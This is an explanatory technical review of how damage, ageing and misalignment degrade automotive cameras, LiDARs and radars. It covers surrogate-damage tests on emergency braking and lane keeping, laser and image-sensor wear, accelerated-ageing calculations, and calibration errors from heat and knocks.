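Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute first searched repair shops and junkyards for real worn parts. They found examples such as a scratched bumper and a slightly misaligned radar with insects stuck to it, but the damage was not varied or severe enough for an experiment. They also interviewed nine organisations, including four carmakers and four suppliers, about the kinds of damage that worried them. The researchers then made surrogates, artificial stand-ins for field damage, on flat plates that they could move from one sensor to another.

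Stowe and colleagues worked in three stages. They first placed many candidate materials in front of stationary sensors aimed at a traffic cone, a car, a pedestrian and a speed sign. They then drove a car with a frame of sensors on its roof towards another car. Finally, they fixed the same kinds of plate to three production cars and tested the cars' own driver assistance.

The first-stage score combined the changes in several sensor outputs on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, where 0 meant little or no change from a sensor with nothing in front of it. Scratched plates averaged 15 percent across the cameras and LiDARs, about the same as untreated plates at 17 percent. Sandblasted plates averaged 44 percent. A cracked piece of windscreen averaged 24 percent, but its scores ranged from 2 percent for a phone camera to 67 percent for a 32-beam LiDAR. The score includes any change, even an improvement,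 so it is better for choosing materials than for measuring harm.

The researchers continued with ten materials, each at three levels of severity. The optical samples were on acrylic about 2 mm thick, and the radar samples were on polyethylene.

| Surrogate | What it imitates | How severity increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sandblasting | Heavy pitting and scratching | 1, 5 and 10 passes |
| Clear sealant | Tree sap | Thicker or more deeply grooved layers |
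| Shellac | A hardened, uneven clear film | 3, 6 and 12 coats |
| Smoke from heated plastic | The film that plastic parts give off onto glass | More plastic burned |
| Coloured or grey film | Tinted or discoloured glass | More layers or darker film |
| Body filler over aluminium mesh | A poor bumper repair | Different amounts of filler over the mesh |
| Clear epoxy | A glued repair | Thicker layers |
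| Steel-reinforced epoxy | A repair with metal-filled glue | Thicker layers |
| Blacktop (driveway patching) | Road tar | Deeper grooves |
| Spruce needles | Trapped plant debris | More needles |

Clean plates gave much the same sensor output as real windscreen and bumper material, so they were reasonable substitutes. The first damaged samples were deliberately extreme, and lighter versions came later. Damage from ten passes of a sandblaster has not been matched to a number of winters or kilometres, so the tests can show the effect of a given amount of damage but not how soon a car would reach it.

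### LiDARs and cameras behind damaged plates

In the driving tests, the sensor car and the target car were both 2010 Chevrolet Impalas with satellite positioning accurate to about 10 centimetres. In a "range sweep", the sensor car closed in on the moving target and then fell back. In a "lane slalom", it weaved towards a parked target. The team ran each manoeuvre at two speeds.

The most expensive LiDAR, which has 128 beams, returned 2,050 points from a target 13 metres away with no plate in front of it, but only 62 through a heavily sandblasted plate, a loss of 97 percent. The average intensity of the points fell from 24.1 to 4.9. The pits scatter light out of the narrow beam on its way to the target and back, so many echoes become too weak to detect.

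The number of points a LiDAR returns from a car falls roughly with the square of the car's distance. Behind the sandblasted plate, the LiDAR returned 62 points from a car 13 metres ahead, as many as it would normally return from a car about 75 metres away (13 × √(2,050/62)).

Clear sealant did less damage, but more than the researchers had expected from a material that looks transparent. A solid-state LiDAR, which has no rotating head, dropped from 666 points to 425 behind the heaviest layer, also at 13 metres. Elsewhere, the study gives 495 and 303 points for the same comparison, but the remaining share is similar, at 61 percent instead of 64. Sealant transmits most of the light but bends it, especially where the layer curves at its edges.

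Even the lightest samples clearly affected this sensor. At 20 metres, a single pass of the sandblaster cut the number of points from about 270 to 150. At 13 metres, the lightest tint left 172 of 495 points, fewer than any other light sample did.

Stowe and colleagues made the target easier to find than it would be on the road. They used the satellite positions to draw a box around the target, 1.8 times its size, and counted the LiDAR points inside. Software in a real car has to find the target without being given its position, and it might not recognise 62 faint points as a car. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have hidden some of the harm. The test track was also nearly empty, with only one vehicle to find.

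They did not test pedestrians in these driving stages either. In the static tests, the pedestrian's clothing reflected so little laser light that the team dropped this target as too difficult to detect. The tests therefore don't show how a pitted cover affects the detection of pedestrians, whom emergency braking is partly meant to protect.

The camera in the driving tests used its own software to detect objects and output those detections rather than images. For most materials, the greatest distance at which it detected the target did not change. With shellac, the study reports that the camera failed to identify the target in nine trials, covering three severities in each of three manoeuvres. But the study's test plan lists shellac in front of this camera only at the lightest severity, which accounts for three of the nine trials. According to an appendix, empty plots for this camera mean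 it was unavailable that day, so the shellac result probably rests on three runs at most, and perhaps fewer. Sealant and the smoke film also shortened the detection distance in some fast runs, though it stayed above 100 metres with the smoke film.

In a separate test with an undamaged cover, the team moved the camera to another saloon of similar size, whose windscreen had a slightly different slope, and did not recalibrate it. The camera's tilt changed by a few degrees and its height by a few centimetres, which put the reported position of a parked car off by several metres. The error grew with distance, and the camera detected the car later than before.

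### What a bumper repair does to radar

Radar waves pass through a plastic bumper because plastic conducts electricity poorly, but repairs can add materials that let less of the signal through. Metal mesh reflects the waves, and metallic particles in glue or paint can weaken them. Body filler contains talc, which Stowe and colleagues say absorbs water if left unpainted. This affects the radar in much the same way as a wet cover.

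To compare real repairs, the team divided a new factory bumper into zones and had a body shop paint them, then cut and mended a second bumper themselves. These are the static-test scores for a long-range 77 GHz radar, on the same scale of 0 to 100 percent:

| Treatment | Change in radar output |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 18% |
| White paint, three coats | 26% |
| White paint, one coat | 37% |
| Metallic red paint, three coats | 45% |
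| Filler spread over an uncut surface | 17% |
| Groove in the surface, filled with putty | 52% |
| Cut right through, mended by plastic welding | 38% |
| Cut right through, mended with epoxy, mesh and putty | 47% |
| Epoxy and mesh behind an uncut surface | 43% |

Metallic paint changed the output more than white paint, and mesh behind an undamaged bumper changed it much more than filler in front, as the physics would suggest. Other results were less expected. Three coats of white paint had less effect than one, and the filled groove had more effect than a repair that contained metal. The team tested two 24 GHz radars on only two of these repairs, and the radars' output changed less behind the repairs than with no treatment. With only one example of each repair, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the particular piece of plastic.

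Replacing the whole bumper avoids filler and mesh but may still reduce radar performance. An aftermarket bumper was 0.1 to 0.2 mm thicker than the factory version and lowered the radar's signal-to-noise ratio by 1 dB, which would reduce its range by about 6 percent. The researchers suggest that the cause could be the extra thickness or moisture absorbed into tiny voids in cheaper plastic.

Mesh does more harm at 24 GHz than at 77 GHz because the waves are longer. A 24 GHz wave is 12.5 mm long and a 77 GHz wave is 3.9 mm long, while the holes in the mesh were 3 to 4 mm wide. As a rule of thumb, a wave passes poorly through a square hole if its wavelength is more than twice the hole's width. For a 3.5 mm hole the limit is 7 mm, so the mesh lets a 77 GHz wave through but blocks most of a 24 GHz wave. In the static tests, filler with mesh scored 49 and 70 percent on the two 24 GHz radars, and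 34 and 48 percent on the two 77 GHz radars.

The 77 GHz radars have an advantage over the 24 GHz ones, but some repairs still impaired them. When the cars were moving, filler with mesh significantly reduced the average number of returns from targets within 45 metres for both 24 GHz radars, the short-range 77 GHz radar and the near scan of the long-range 77 GHz radar. Epoxy and steel-reinforced epoxy also reduced returns for the short-range 77 GHz radar and the near scan of the long-range one. Beyond 45 metres, the only significant loss was in that near scan, behind steel-reinforced epoxy.

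The strength of the echo changed more than the position that the radars reported. The study gives this strength as radar cross-section, the size of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo, in decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm). In the fast slalom, the short-range 24 GHz radar measured the target at about −6 dBsm with no plate and −18 behind the medium mesh sample. A drop of 12 dB means that the echo had one-sixteenth of its former power, which would halve the radar's range. (The study calls this an 82 percent decrease, but 12 dB is 94 percent.)

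The same radar's reading rose by 14 dB, to about +8 dBsm, behind a light layer of spruce needles. The needles cannot have made the car reflect 25 times as much power. The researchers think they may have removed the weakest echoes from the data, leaving only the strong ones in the average. The slaloms also produced little data to average, because this radar tracked the parked car only at short distances and the long-range 24 GHz radar failed to track it even with no plate.

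### Three cars with emergency braking

A driver assistance function can still work with a weaker signal if the car has a second sensor or enough margin to tolerate the loss. Stowe and colleagues tested this on three production cars that combine a forward radar with a camera behind the windscreen. They drove each car at 25 miles (40 kilometres) an hour towards a stationary soft target built to resemble a small car to both sensors. They covered the radar with each sample in turn and left the camera clear.

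Two of the cars warned the driver and braked in every run. The third, which the study calls Vehicle 1, lost both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking behind several of the samples:

| Sample in front of Vehicle 1's radar | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear epoxy | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Blacktop | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Failed | Failed | Not run |
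| Body filler with mesh | Worked | Worked | Failed |
| Spruce needles | Worked | Worked | Failed |

Warning and braking always failed together. Clear epoxy had no effect at any severity, while even the lightest layer of steel-reinforced epoxy disabled both functions. Repairs made with the two epoxies could look much the same to someone inspecting the bumper, especially under paint.

The study could not establish why the other two cars were unaffected. Their cameras may have been enough to trigger braking, or their radar software may have depended less on the strength of the echo. Testing each car with the camera covered as well would have helped separate these explanations. It would also have better represented an old car, whose windscreen and bumper have both aged. Three cars are too few to show how common a failure like Vehicle 1's would be.

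Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, worked in all three cars with every sample. The researchers attributed this partly to the camera and partly to the system being able to follow the car ahead for many seconds before it has to react. Radar also picks out a moving car more easily than a stopped one, which has the same Doppler shift as the signs and barriers around it. A driver therefore can't infer from working cruise control that emergency braking works too.

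The dashboard warnings were also unreliable. To see whether Vehicle 1 would detect the problem, the team put the heaviest steel-reinforced epoxy over its radar and repeated the braking test. The car displayed a fault and showed its radar functions as unavailable only after about three runs, or 15 minutes. Removing the sample and restarting the car restored them. Vehicle 3 displayed warnings during the tests but continued to brake, and Vehicle 2 displayed none.

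Several manufacturers had told the researchers that a car would switch off a function if it detected a degraded sensor. Stowe and colleagues think the tests supported this, particularly for collision warning and emergency braking. The results for Vehicle 1 support it only in part. The car eventually reported the functions as unavailable, but earlier runs had shown that they could stop working before any warning appeared.

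### Lane markings through damaged glass

To test lane keeping and lane departure warning, the team placed the optical samples in front of the windscreen camera in Vehicles 1 and 3. They drove at 35 miles (56 kilometres) an hour on a straight test road with a dashed yellow line on the left and a solid white line on the right. They compared video of the road with the lane symbols on the dashboard, and measured how long each car missed a line or failed to warn when crossing it.

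In Vehicle 1, tint, sealant and shellac greatly reduced detection of both lines, and the smoke film mainly affected the left one. But the car missed the left line about 60 percent of the time even with a clear camera, so the added harm on that side is hard to judge. There was no usable sandblasting result for this car because the video was poor.

Vehicle 3 performed better overall. Light and medium shellac and heavy sandblasting affected it most. Medium sandblasting also reduced detection of both lines, but light sandblasting did not. The sandblasting test is the closest the study comes to testing lane keeping behind a pitted windscreen, and it consists of one run at each severity in one car.

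Both cars detected the solid white line more often than the dashed yellow one, perhaps because the white line contrasted better with the road and had no gaps. The green film may also have made the yellow line harder to detect, since a single layer transmitted 75 percent of green light but only 10 percent of yellow. However, Vehicle 3 had no comparable difficulty with the film.

### Why heavier damage sometimes did less harm

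Sensors sometimes performed better behind more material. The solid-state LiDAR returned 495 points with no plate, 428 behind light sealant, 454 behind medium and 303 behind heavy. Vehicle 3 made few lane errors with medium sealant but more with light or heavy sealant. In one of the fast range sweeps, the short-range 24 GHz radar tracked the target most often behind the heaviest sample of filler and mesh.

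Stowe and colleagues suggest that the heavy sample suppressed weak radar echoes and left mainly the strong ones from the car, which made the software's task easier. This could happen on an empty test track where the only object of interest is a large metal car. In traffic, losing weak echoes would be more of a problem because one of them might come from a pedestrian.

Another possible explanation is how the team made the samples. All three severities of filler and mesh contained the same mesh under different amounts of filler. The mesh blocks most of a 24 GHz signal, so the heavy sample need not do more harm than the light one. The shellac samples had a similar problem. Vehicle 3 made fewer errors behind twelve coats than behind three or six, and the researchers noticed fewer air bubbles in the thickest sample. Bubbles distort light, so the number of coats was a poor measure of optical damage.

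Chance may account for some of the rest, because the team often made only one run per condition. In the roof-frame tests, the medium and heavy samples in front of the 128-beam LiDAR were all sandblasted, while those in front of the solid-state LiDAR all used sealant. The two results at 13 metres therefore don't show which type of LiDAR is less affected by damage.

Because of these reversals, the heaviest damage may not be the worst case for testing. In the lane tests, once a lighter sample had stopped Vehicle 1 from detecting any lines, the team skipped the heavier ones, assuming that more damage would be at least as bad. The results for Vehicle 3, which they tested at every severity, show that this assumption can be wrong for sealant and shellac. A manufacturer that tested only a heavily damaged cover could miss a lighter defect that causes more errors.

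## Do the sensors themselves wear out?

A sensor contains lasers, lenses, glue, solder and sometimes a motor, and all of them age. Engineers understand most of the ways these parts wear, but they have published much less about how much performance a finished sensor loses over ten or fifteen years. In the few public tests, cameras have kept most of their sharpness. LiDARs have more parts that can wear, and according to Chang and colleagues, they fail more often than cameras or radars.

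### How a camera goes out of focus

A car camera has a stack of small lenses in a barrel, and in many designs adhesive holds the barrel at a fixed distance from the image sensor. That distance must be accurate to within a few micrometres. With an f/2 lens, whose focal length is twice the width of its opening, moving the sensor by 10 micrometres spreads each point of light into a disc 5 micrometres wide, wider than many car cameras' pixels. Adhesive can shrink as it keeps curing, swell when it absorbs moisture, or slowly deform under stress. The lenses can also shift or tilt inside the barrel.

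*Analysis of package design of optic modules for automotive cameras* (Kühn, Pandey and colleagues, 2020) compared the effects of vibration and repeated heating and cooling on sharpness. Vibration did not affect the optical performance of the lens stack, and its overall effect was negligible compared with that of the temperature cycles.

Temperature cycles damage sensors because their materials expand by different amounts. *Realization, multi-field coupled simulation and characterization of a thermo-mechanically robust LiDAR front end* (Kettelgerdes, Mezmer and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for large silicon image sensors on ordinary glass-fibre circuit boards. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length per degree and the board by about 15. If both warm by 95 degrees, the board grows about 11 micrometres more than a chip 10 mm wide. This difference bends the solder joints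 between them back and forth with each cycle, and some may eventually crack. The researchers built their test modules on glass instead, which can match silicon's expansion more closely.

Image sensors can develop defective pixels. Heat releases some electrons in a pixel even in darkness, and this dark current roughly doubles with every 6 to 8 °C rise in temperature. Damage to the silicon can permanently raise the dark current in individual pixels. Suppose a damaged pixel releases 10,000 electrons a second, or 200 during a 20-millisecond exposure. By day, when light adds perhaps 10,000 electrons, the extra 200 are hardly visible. At night, light from a dark coat might add only 50, so the damaged pixel appears as a bright dot.

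The camera's processor can usually replace one defective pixel with an average of its neighbours, but a cluster or a dead row is harder to hide. Possenti and colleagues also list strong outside light, such as a LiDAR's laser, as a cause of permanent pixel damage unrelated to the camera's age. One vehicle's sensor could therefore damage another's.

### What wears in a LiDAR

As a laser diode ages, it converts less of its electrical power into light. For a large target, a LiDAR's range is proportional to the square root of the laser's power, so a 20 percent loss of power reduces the range by about 11 percent. If the window also transmits only 90 percent of the light in each direction, the range falls to 0.9 × √0.8, or about 80 percent, of its original value.

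The detector can lose sensitivity, which shortens the range in the same way, and it can also become noisier. Suppose a LiDAR accepts an echo when the signal exceeds five times the typical size of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and grows by 20 percent, the same threshold is now 4.2 times the noise, and false echoes become about 50 times as frequent. Raising the threshold by 20 percent would prevent this but shorten the range by about 9 percent. Chang and colleagues warn that false echoes can make an automated vehicle steer around objects that aren't there.

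Scanning LiDARs also have moving parts. Friction in a worn mechanism slows the scan, so the software receives fewer frames per second and fast objects become harder to track. The mechanism may also fail to steer the beam into the corners of the field of view. Scanners with tiny tilting mirrors wear less than those with a spinning mechanism. A flash LiDAR avoids this wear because it lights the whole scene at once, but its range is often shorter.

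Chang and colleagues' review also covers parts that affect the components around them. Rubber seals can crack after years of hot summers and cold winters, letting in dust that no washer can reach and moisture that corrodes metal. The paste that carries heat away from the laser can degrade, so the laser runs hotter and gives less light. Transistors in different chips age at different rates, so the chips gradually fall out of sync and the LiDAR starts to drop frames, although the points in the remaining frames still look normal.

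### Radar amplifiers and antennas

A car radar has no motor and usually no lens that needs focusing, but its transmit amplifier can weaken, its receivers can become noisier, and a cracked solder joint can disconnect an antenna. A weak amplifier shortens the radar's range fairly little, because range depends on the fourth root of the power. A 20 percent loss of power shortens the range by about 5 percent.

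Losing an antenna also reduces range modestly but can affect angle measurement more. A radar with three transmitting and four receiving antennas has 12 pairs to combine. If one receiver fails, nine pairs remain, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to three-quarters of its original value, and the radar keeps about 93 percent of its range. Losing a receiver at the end of the row shortens the row, so the radar can no longer separate some objects that are close together. Losing one in the middle leaves a gap, which can make a strong reflector such as a guardrail produce weaker false echoes in other directions.

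These figures follow from how radar works and are not measurements of old radars. Public data on ageing seem even scarcer for car radars than for cameras and LiDARs.

### Compressing years into weeks

Nobody wants to wait ten years to learn whether a laser lasts ten years. Manufacturers use accelerated ageing instead, which exposes a part to harsher conditions than in use so that years of wear appear in weeks or months. For damage caused by steady heat, they usually convert test time into service time with the Arrhenius relation, which chemists first used for the speed of reactions:

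t = A exp(Eₐ / kT)

Here t is the time to failure, T is the temperature in kelvin, A is a constant for the device, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier that atoms must overcome for the damage to advance. The higher the barrier, the more a rise in temperature shortens the part's life.

In *High reliability of 1550nm triple junction laser diode for long-range automotive LiDAR*, Aboujja, Pappas and Chu (2023) applied this method to a laser diode they had developed. They ran 30 diodes at 90 °C for more than 1,000 hours and estimated a mean time to failure of 248,000 hours at 20 °C and 57,000 hours at 50 °C. They put the requirement for cars at 8,000 hours.

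The two estimates reveal the activation energy behind them. Dividing the Arrhenius relation at 20 °C (293.15 K) by the same relation at 50 °C (323.15 K) removes A, which leaves

Eₐ = k ln(248,000 / 57,000) / (1/293.15 − 1/323.15) = 0.40 eV

With this value, the mean life at the test temperature of 90 °C would be about 11,700 hours. The 30 diodes ran for about 30,000 hours in total. If none failed, the usual statistical method would give a mean life above 13,000 hours at that temperature, with 90 percent confidence. The published estimates are therefore about what a test with few or no failures would produce.

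The extrapolation depends heavily on the activation energy, and a life test at a single temperature cannot measure it. The value has to come from tests at other temperatures or from experience with similar devices. Starting from the same 11,700 hours at 90 °C, small changes in it have large effects:

| Activation energy | Mean life at 50 °C | Mean life at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 38,000 hours | 116,000 hours |
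| 0.4 eV | 57,000 hours | 248,000 hours |
| 0.5 eV | 85,000 hours | 532,000 hours |

Even the lowest figure is well above 8,000 hours, so this uncertainty alone doesn't overturn the result. The calculation also assumes that the same process causes the damage at every temperature. If moisture corrodes the diode slowly at 20 °C, a test in dry heat at 90 °C may not show it. The test pulses lasted 100 microseconds, whereas a LiDAR that times its echoes usually sends pulses of a few nanoseconds with a higher peak power.

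A further assumption is that running 30 diodes for 1,000 hours is as informative as running one for 30,000. This is true only if a diode is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its ten-thousandth. That is roughly the case for failures from random defects, but failures from wear become more likely with age. By the Arrhenius relation, 1,000 hours at 90 °C correspond to about 4,900 hours at 50 °C. A 1,000-hour test would therefore not have reached the equivalent of 8,000 hours at 50 °C, and it would have missed any wear that begins after 6,000 hours, however many diodes the team had tested.

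Degraded heat paste shortens a laser's life by making it run hotter. By the same relation, with an activation energy of 0.40 eV, a laser that runs at 60 °C instead of 50 °C loses about a third of its expected life.

### Why a mean life says little about gradual loss

If the failure rate is constant, as the calculation assumes, a mean time to failure of 57,000 hours implies that 13 percent of diodes fail within 8,000 hours (1 − exp(−8,000/57,000)). At 20 °C, the share is about 3 percent. If the published means are cautious lower limits, the true shares are smaller.

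The mean also depends on what counts as a failure. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Approach for Laser Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2022) reports on small surface-emitting lasers aged at 85 to 150 °C for up to 3,500 hours, with the current held constant within each test. It defines failure as a loss of 1 dB, or about 20 percent, of the original output power. A laser that had lost 19 percent would still count as working, though that loss would reduce a LiDAR's range by about a tenth.

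Two lasers can reach the 20 percent mark after the same number of hours even if one loses power steadily from the first day and the other keeps nearly full power until shortly before that point. The first would leave the LiDAR with a shorter range for most of its life. A developer who wants to know what point clouds an eight-year-old car produces therefore needs the whole curve of power against time, not just the time to failure, and how much that curve varies between lasers.

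### A test bench for whole LiDARs

Tests of single parts also leave out how the parts affect one another. For *Accelerated Real-Life (ARL) Testing and Characterization of Automotive LiDAR Sensors* (2023), Kettelgerdes, Hillmann and colleagues therefore built a bench that ages complete LiDARs while they run. It holds three short-range flash LiDARs from Continental, each with 128 by 32 pixels and a range of 0.5 to 25 metres.

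A cooling plate takes the sensors from −10 to 85 °C and back in 5-degree steps over six hours. At each step, a turntable sweeps them past a set of targets about one pixel at a time, stopping for ten frames each time. Three strips in the middle reflect 18, 50 and 80 percent of the light, and the strength of their echoes shows the beam profile, which is how the laser's light is distributed across the field of view.

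The bench also counts dead pixels and records how much each pixel's distance and brightness readings vary between frames. Patterned targets on either side let the researchers repeat the intrinsic calibration and check whether it has changed. The researchers also log the laser's current, voltage and temperature, hoping that these easy measurements can later be used to detect wear in a car that has no test targets.

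The bench measures the beam profile through the LiDAR's own detector, so the method assumes that the detector and its optics are equally efficient in every direction. If a group of pixels lost sensitivity, the measurement would look the same as if the laser had dimmed there. Which of the two happened hardly matters for detecting objects, but it matters for deciding which part to improve. Flash LiDARs also have no scanner, so the bench can't show how the moving parts in other designs wear.

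The 2023 paper presents the bench and sample data and leaves the ageing results to later work. The team published a follow-up on accelerated LiDAR testing in 2024. *VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) cites the follow-up to support the need for reliability tests, but gives no figures for how much LiDAR performance declined. How much laser power or how many pixels a typical car LiDAR loses over its life therefore remains poorly documented in public.

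### Do cameras lose sharpness with age?

Two sets of results from Germany seem to disagree about cameras. The first comes from VALISENS, a research project that combines sensors on cars with sensors at road junctions. Wan and colleagues report that the project's initial tests found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration after repeated heating and cooling under LV124, a German carmakers' standard. They therefore designed their camera monitoring to detect other problems, including dirt, ice, fogging and permanent defects in the image sensor.

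They also measured how lens problems affected a YOLO-based detector on the road. Its mAP was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with leaves covering part of it. Each score comes from only 50 to 60 samples. They didn't test a defective image sensor, so the scores don't show how many objects a camera with dead pixels would miss.

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging*, did find a gradual change. The study put six series-production cameras through 2,000 temperature cycles, equivalent to 80 percent of their expected life under LV124. The standard converts cycles with the Coffin–Manson model, in which the number of cycles a part survives falls with a power of the temperature swing:

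N ∝ (ΔT)⁻ᶜ

If c is 2.5, a swing of 120 degrees does as much damage as about 16 swings of 40 degrees.

The cameras' sharpness increased slightly over the first 250 cycles, then levelled off and slowly declined. After 2,000 cycles, all six kept more than half of the contrast at 60 line pairs per millimetre, a pattern in which each stripe is about 8 micrometres wide on the image sensor. This threshold doesn't show how much contrast they had lost, because cameras that began at 0.8 and 0.55 could both end above 0.5. But the change in sharpness was regular enough for a model to estimate a camera's age from its sharpness curve with an average error of 126 cycles, or about 5 percent of its expected life.

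The cameras' image sensors had probably moved towards their lenses. A lens typically focuses blue light slightly closer to itself than red light, and the cameras' plane of best focus had moved from near the red focus towards the blue one. If a sensor started slightly too far from the lens, it would have moved into focus and then out again, which could explain why sharpness rose before it fell.

This would also help to reconcile the two results. Near best focus, a small movement hardly changes the sharpness, and a camera that has moved past best focus may be exactly as sharp as when it was new, so a short test could easily miss the movement. VALISENS reports only initial cycling, while the 2026 study continued for 2,000 cycles and measured three colours separately. The teams may also define a significant loss differently, since the 2026 study describes the slow decline as long-term stability.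 The cameras may have differed as well. Fraunhofer IVI, a German transport research institute, took part in both projects, so they are not fully independent.

Other tests have also found small effects. In a master's thesis, *Development of a method to predict image sensor remaining useful lifetime*, Alfuqara (2024) exposed an image sensor to rapid temperature changes and tracked dead pixels, image quality and the confidence of an object detector. The effect was too small to predict when the sensor would fail, and much smaller than that of rain or fog. For comparison, in *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues found that heating lenses from room temperature to 85 °C changed their contrast at 60 line pairs per millimetre by about 10 percent. A camera may therefore differ between a hot day and a cool one by as much as some cameras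 change over years.

A loss of focus mainly affects the detection of distant objects. Researchers at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt (THI), a Bavarian university of applied sciences, moved an image sensor by up to 50 micrometres relative to its lens and photographed objects 2 to 100 metres away. According to THI's *20. SAFIR Newsletter December 2024* (2024), sharpness significantly affected detection beyond 40 metres, while nearer objects were large enough to be detected despite the blur. In one scene with objects at 40 metres, the detector's confidence scores fell and it missed more objects when the sensor was 30 or 40 micrometres out of position.

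The cameras in the 2026 study had probably moved less than that. In a simple model of an f/2 lens, a shift of 30 micrometres reduces the contrast at 60 line pairs per millimetre to about 0.28, well below the 0.5 that all six cameras exceeded. But no single level of sharpness separates a safe camera from an unsafe one. *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, which tested six detectors on pedestrians and cars up to 100 metres away, found a much more complex relationship between blur and detection than earlier studies had. A real lens focuses different parts of the picture at different distances behind the lens, so a movement that blurs the centre can sharpen a corner.

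Six cameras are also too few to reliably reveal an uncommon defect. If one camera in 20 left the factory with a weak glue joint, a random sample of six would have a 74 percent chance of including none of the defective ones. Testing with temperature cycles alone leaves out long exposure to damp air and years of sunlight, which can yellow plastics and adhesives. The evidence suggests that a well-made camera keeps most of its sharpness through years of heating and cooling, but it is less informative about the worst cameras in a fleet.

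### Why so few ageing data are public

Kettelgerdes and colleagues give several reasons for the lack of data on how LiDARs age. Manufacturers treat degradation data as sensitive, because evidence that a laser loses power could help a competitor or a customer making a warranty claim. LiDARs are still expensive, and few researchers want to buy several for wear tests. Laboratories also have no agreed ageing procedure for LiDARs, so any results they publish might not be comparable.

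Standards such as LV124 specify stress tests for a car's electronic parts, but a part can pass them while its output slowly gets worse. Camera validation still relies on subjective checks. *Towards Objective Lifecycle Validation of Automotive Cameras* (2024) proposes replacing these with measurements of image quality over the vehicle's whole life.

Much of the public work depends on cooperation with a manufacturer. Continental supplied the LiDARs for the test bench and was a partner in KI-LiDAR, the German research project behind it, which THI lists as running from 2019 to 2022. Continental's subsidiary Conti Temic was the partner in AURORA, a camera-ageing project that THI scheduled to end on 30 November 2026. Such cooperation gives researchers sensors and internal signals that would otherwise be hard to get, but it also means that much of the evidence concerns one supplier's products.

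AURORA's long-term plan is to collect data from cars on the road. Each car would start with a lifetime model based on laboratory tests and regularly send measurements of its sensors' condition to a shared database. Software would use these measurements to improve the model and send the updated version back to the cars. This would relate laboratory test cycles to years of real use, which chamber tests alone cannot do. But the failure and lifetime data would go to sensor makers and carmakers under agreed usage rights, so outside researchers might not see them.

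## How do heat, vibration and knocks shift calibration?

A clean, undamaged sensor can report objects in the wrong place if it has moved since its last calibration. Heat typically moves parts by micrometres, and most of that movement reverses when the sensor cools. A knock or a worn bracket can move the whole sensor by a millimetre or more, and the error remains until someone adjusts the sensor or software accounts for its new position. A manufacturer can measure the effect of heat in a test chamber and store a correction for each temperature, but it can't prepare a correction for a knock in advance.

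### Heat moves parts by micrometres, knocks by millimetres

After every start, a camera's electronics heat its casing, lens and mount, which expand and shift the picture across the image sensor. According to *Optomechanical industrial-level camera modifications for repeatable thermal image drift*, warm-up usually takes between several minutes and two hours, and the picture moves by a tenth of a pixel to several pixels. Those figures are for industrial cameras, and a small car camera may behave differently. But many car journeys are shorter than two hours, so some cameras may rarely reach a steady temperature.

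Heat also changes the focus and scale of the picture. An aluminium lens barrel 10 mm long grows by about 14 micrometres when it warms by 60 degrees. With a focal length of 6 mm, this enlarges the picture by 0.23 percent. An object 900 pixels from the centre moves outwards by two pixels. If software uses a car's width in the picture to estimate its distance, the estimate for a car 50 metres ahead changes by only 12 centimetres. Designers can cancel part of the effect by combining materials that expand differently.

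The same deformation alters both scale and sharpness, so measuring one should give some information about the other. Kettelgerdes, Böhm and Elger tested this in *Correlating Intrinsic Parameters and Sharpness for Condition Monitoring of Automotive Imaging Sensors* (2022), using a time-of-flight camera, which lights the scene and measures distance at every pixel. They measured the camera's intrinsic calibration and MTF at several temperatures and found that the calibration partly predicted the loss of sharpness. A car that recalibrates its camera accurately could therefore also get a rough indication that the lens is going out of focus.

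Uneven heating can tilt a sensor. Suppose a camera is mounted on a plastic bracket with two 30 mm legs set 50 mm apart, and the sun warms one leg 20 degrees more than the other. The warmer leg grows about 0.04 mm longer, which tilts the camera by 0.05 degrees. If a knock pushes one side of the same bracket back by 1 mm, the camera turns by 1.1 degrees, more than 20 times as far.

A radar can become misaligned when its bracket wears, when a small collision moves the radar or the bumper in front of it, or when a workshop replaces the radar without specialised equipment (Burza, 2024, *Overview of Radar Alignment Methods and Analysis of Radar Misalignment's Impact*). A displaced bumper can bend the radar waves even if the radar has not moved.

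A forward camera often hangs from a bracket glued to the windscreen, so replacing the windscreen also replaces the camera's mount. In Stowe and colleagues' test of a camera behind a different windscreen, a few degrees of tilt made a parked car appear several metres out of place, which suggests how large the error could be if nobody recalibrates. Suspension work tilts the whole car. If the rear of a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase sinks by 20 mm, forward-facing sensors point 0.4 degrees higher and rear-facing ones 0.4 degrees lower, though none has moved relative to the body. A heavy load in the boot can have the same effect until the driver unloads it.

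### How a small angle becomes a large error

If a sensor turns sideways by an angle ε, measured in radians, an object at distance d appears about d·ε from its true position. Errors up and down can be much more serious for a single camera, because it may estimate distance from the point where an object touches the road. For a camera at height h above a flat road, that point lies at an angle φ below the horizon, where

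tan φ = h/d, so d ≈ h/φ for small angles

If the camera has tilted by ε, the software uses φ − ε or φ + ε instead of φ. The resulting distance error is approximately

Δd ≈ d²ε/h

For a camera 1.4 metres above the road and a car 50 metres ahead, the angle φ from the horizontal down to the base of the car is only 1.6 degrees, so a tilt of 0.1 degrees changes the estimated distance by about 3 metres. At 100 metres the error is four times as large. A downward tilt is more dangerous than an upward one because it makes the car seem too far away, so the system would brake late.

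| Angle error | Shift in the picture (focal length 1,000 pixels) | Sideways error at 100 m | Distance estimated for a car at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 1.7 pixels | 0.17 m | 47 or 53 m |
| 0.5° | 8.7 pixels | 0.87 m | 38 or 73 m |
| 1° | 17.5 pixels | 1.75 m | 31 or 133 m |

The last column uses the exact formula, because the approximation fails once ε is a sizeable part of φ. The column also assumes that the software uses only the road plane. A real system can check the result against radar, the apparent width of the car or the position of the horizon. Even so, a thermal shift of only two or three pixels can matter if it is vertical.

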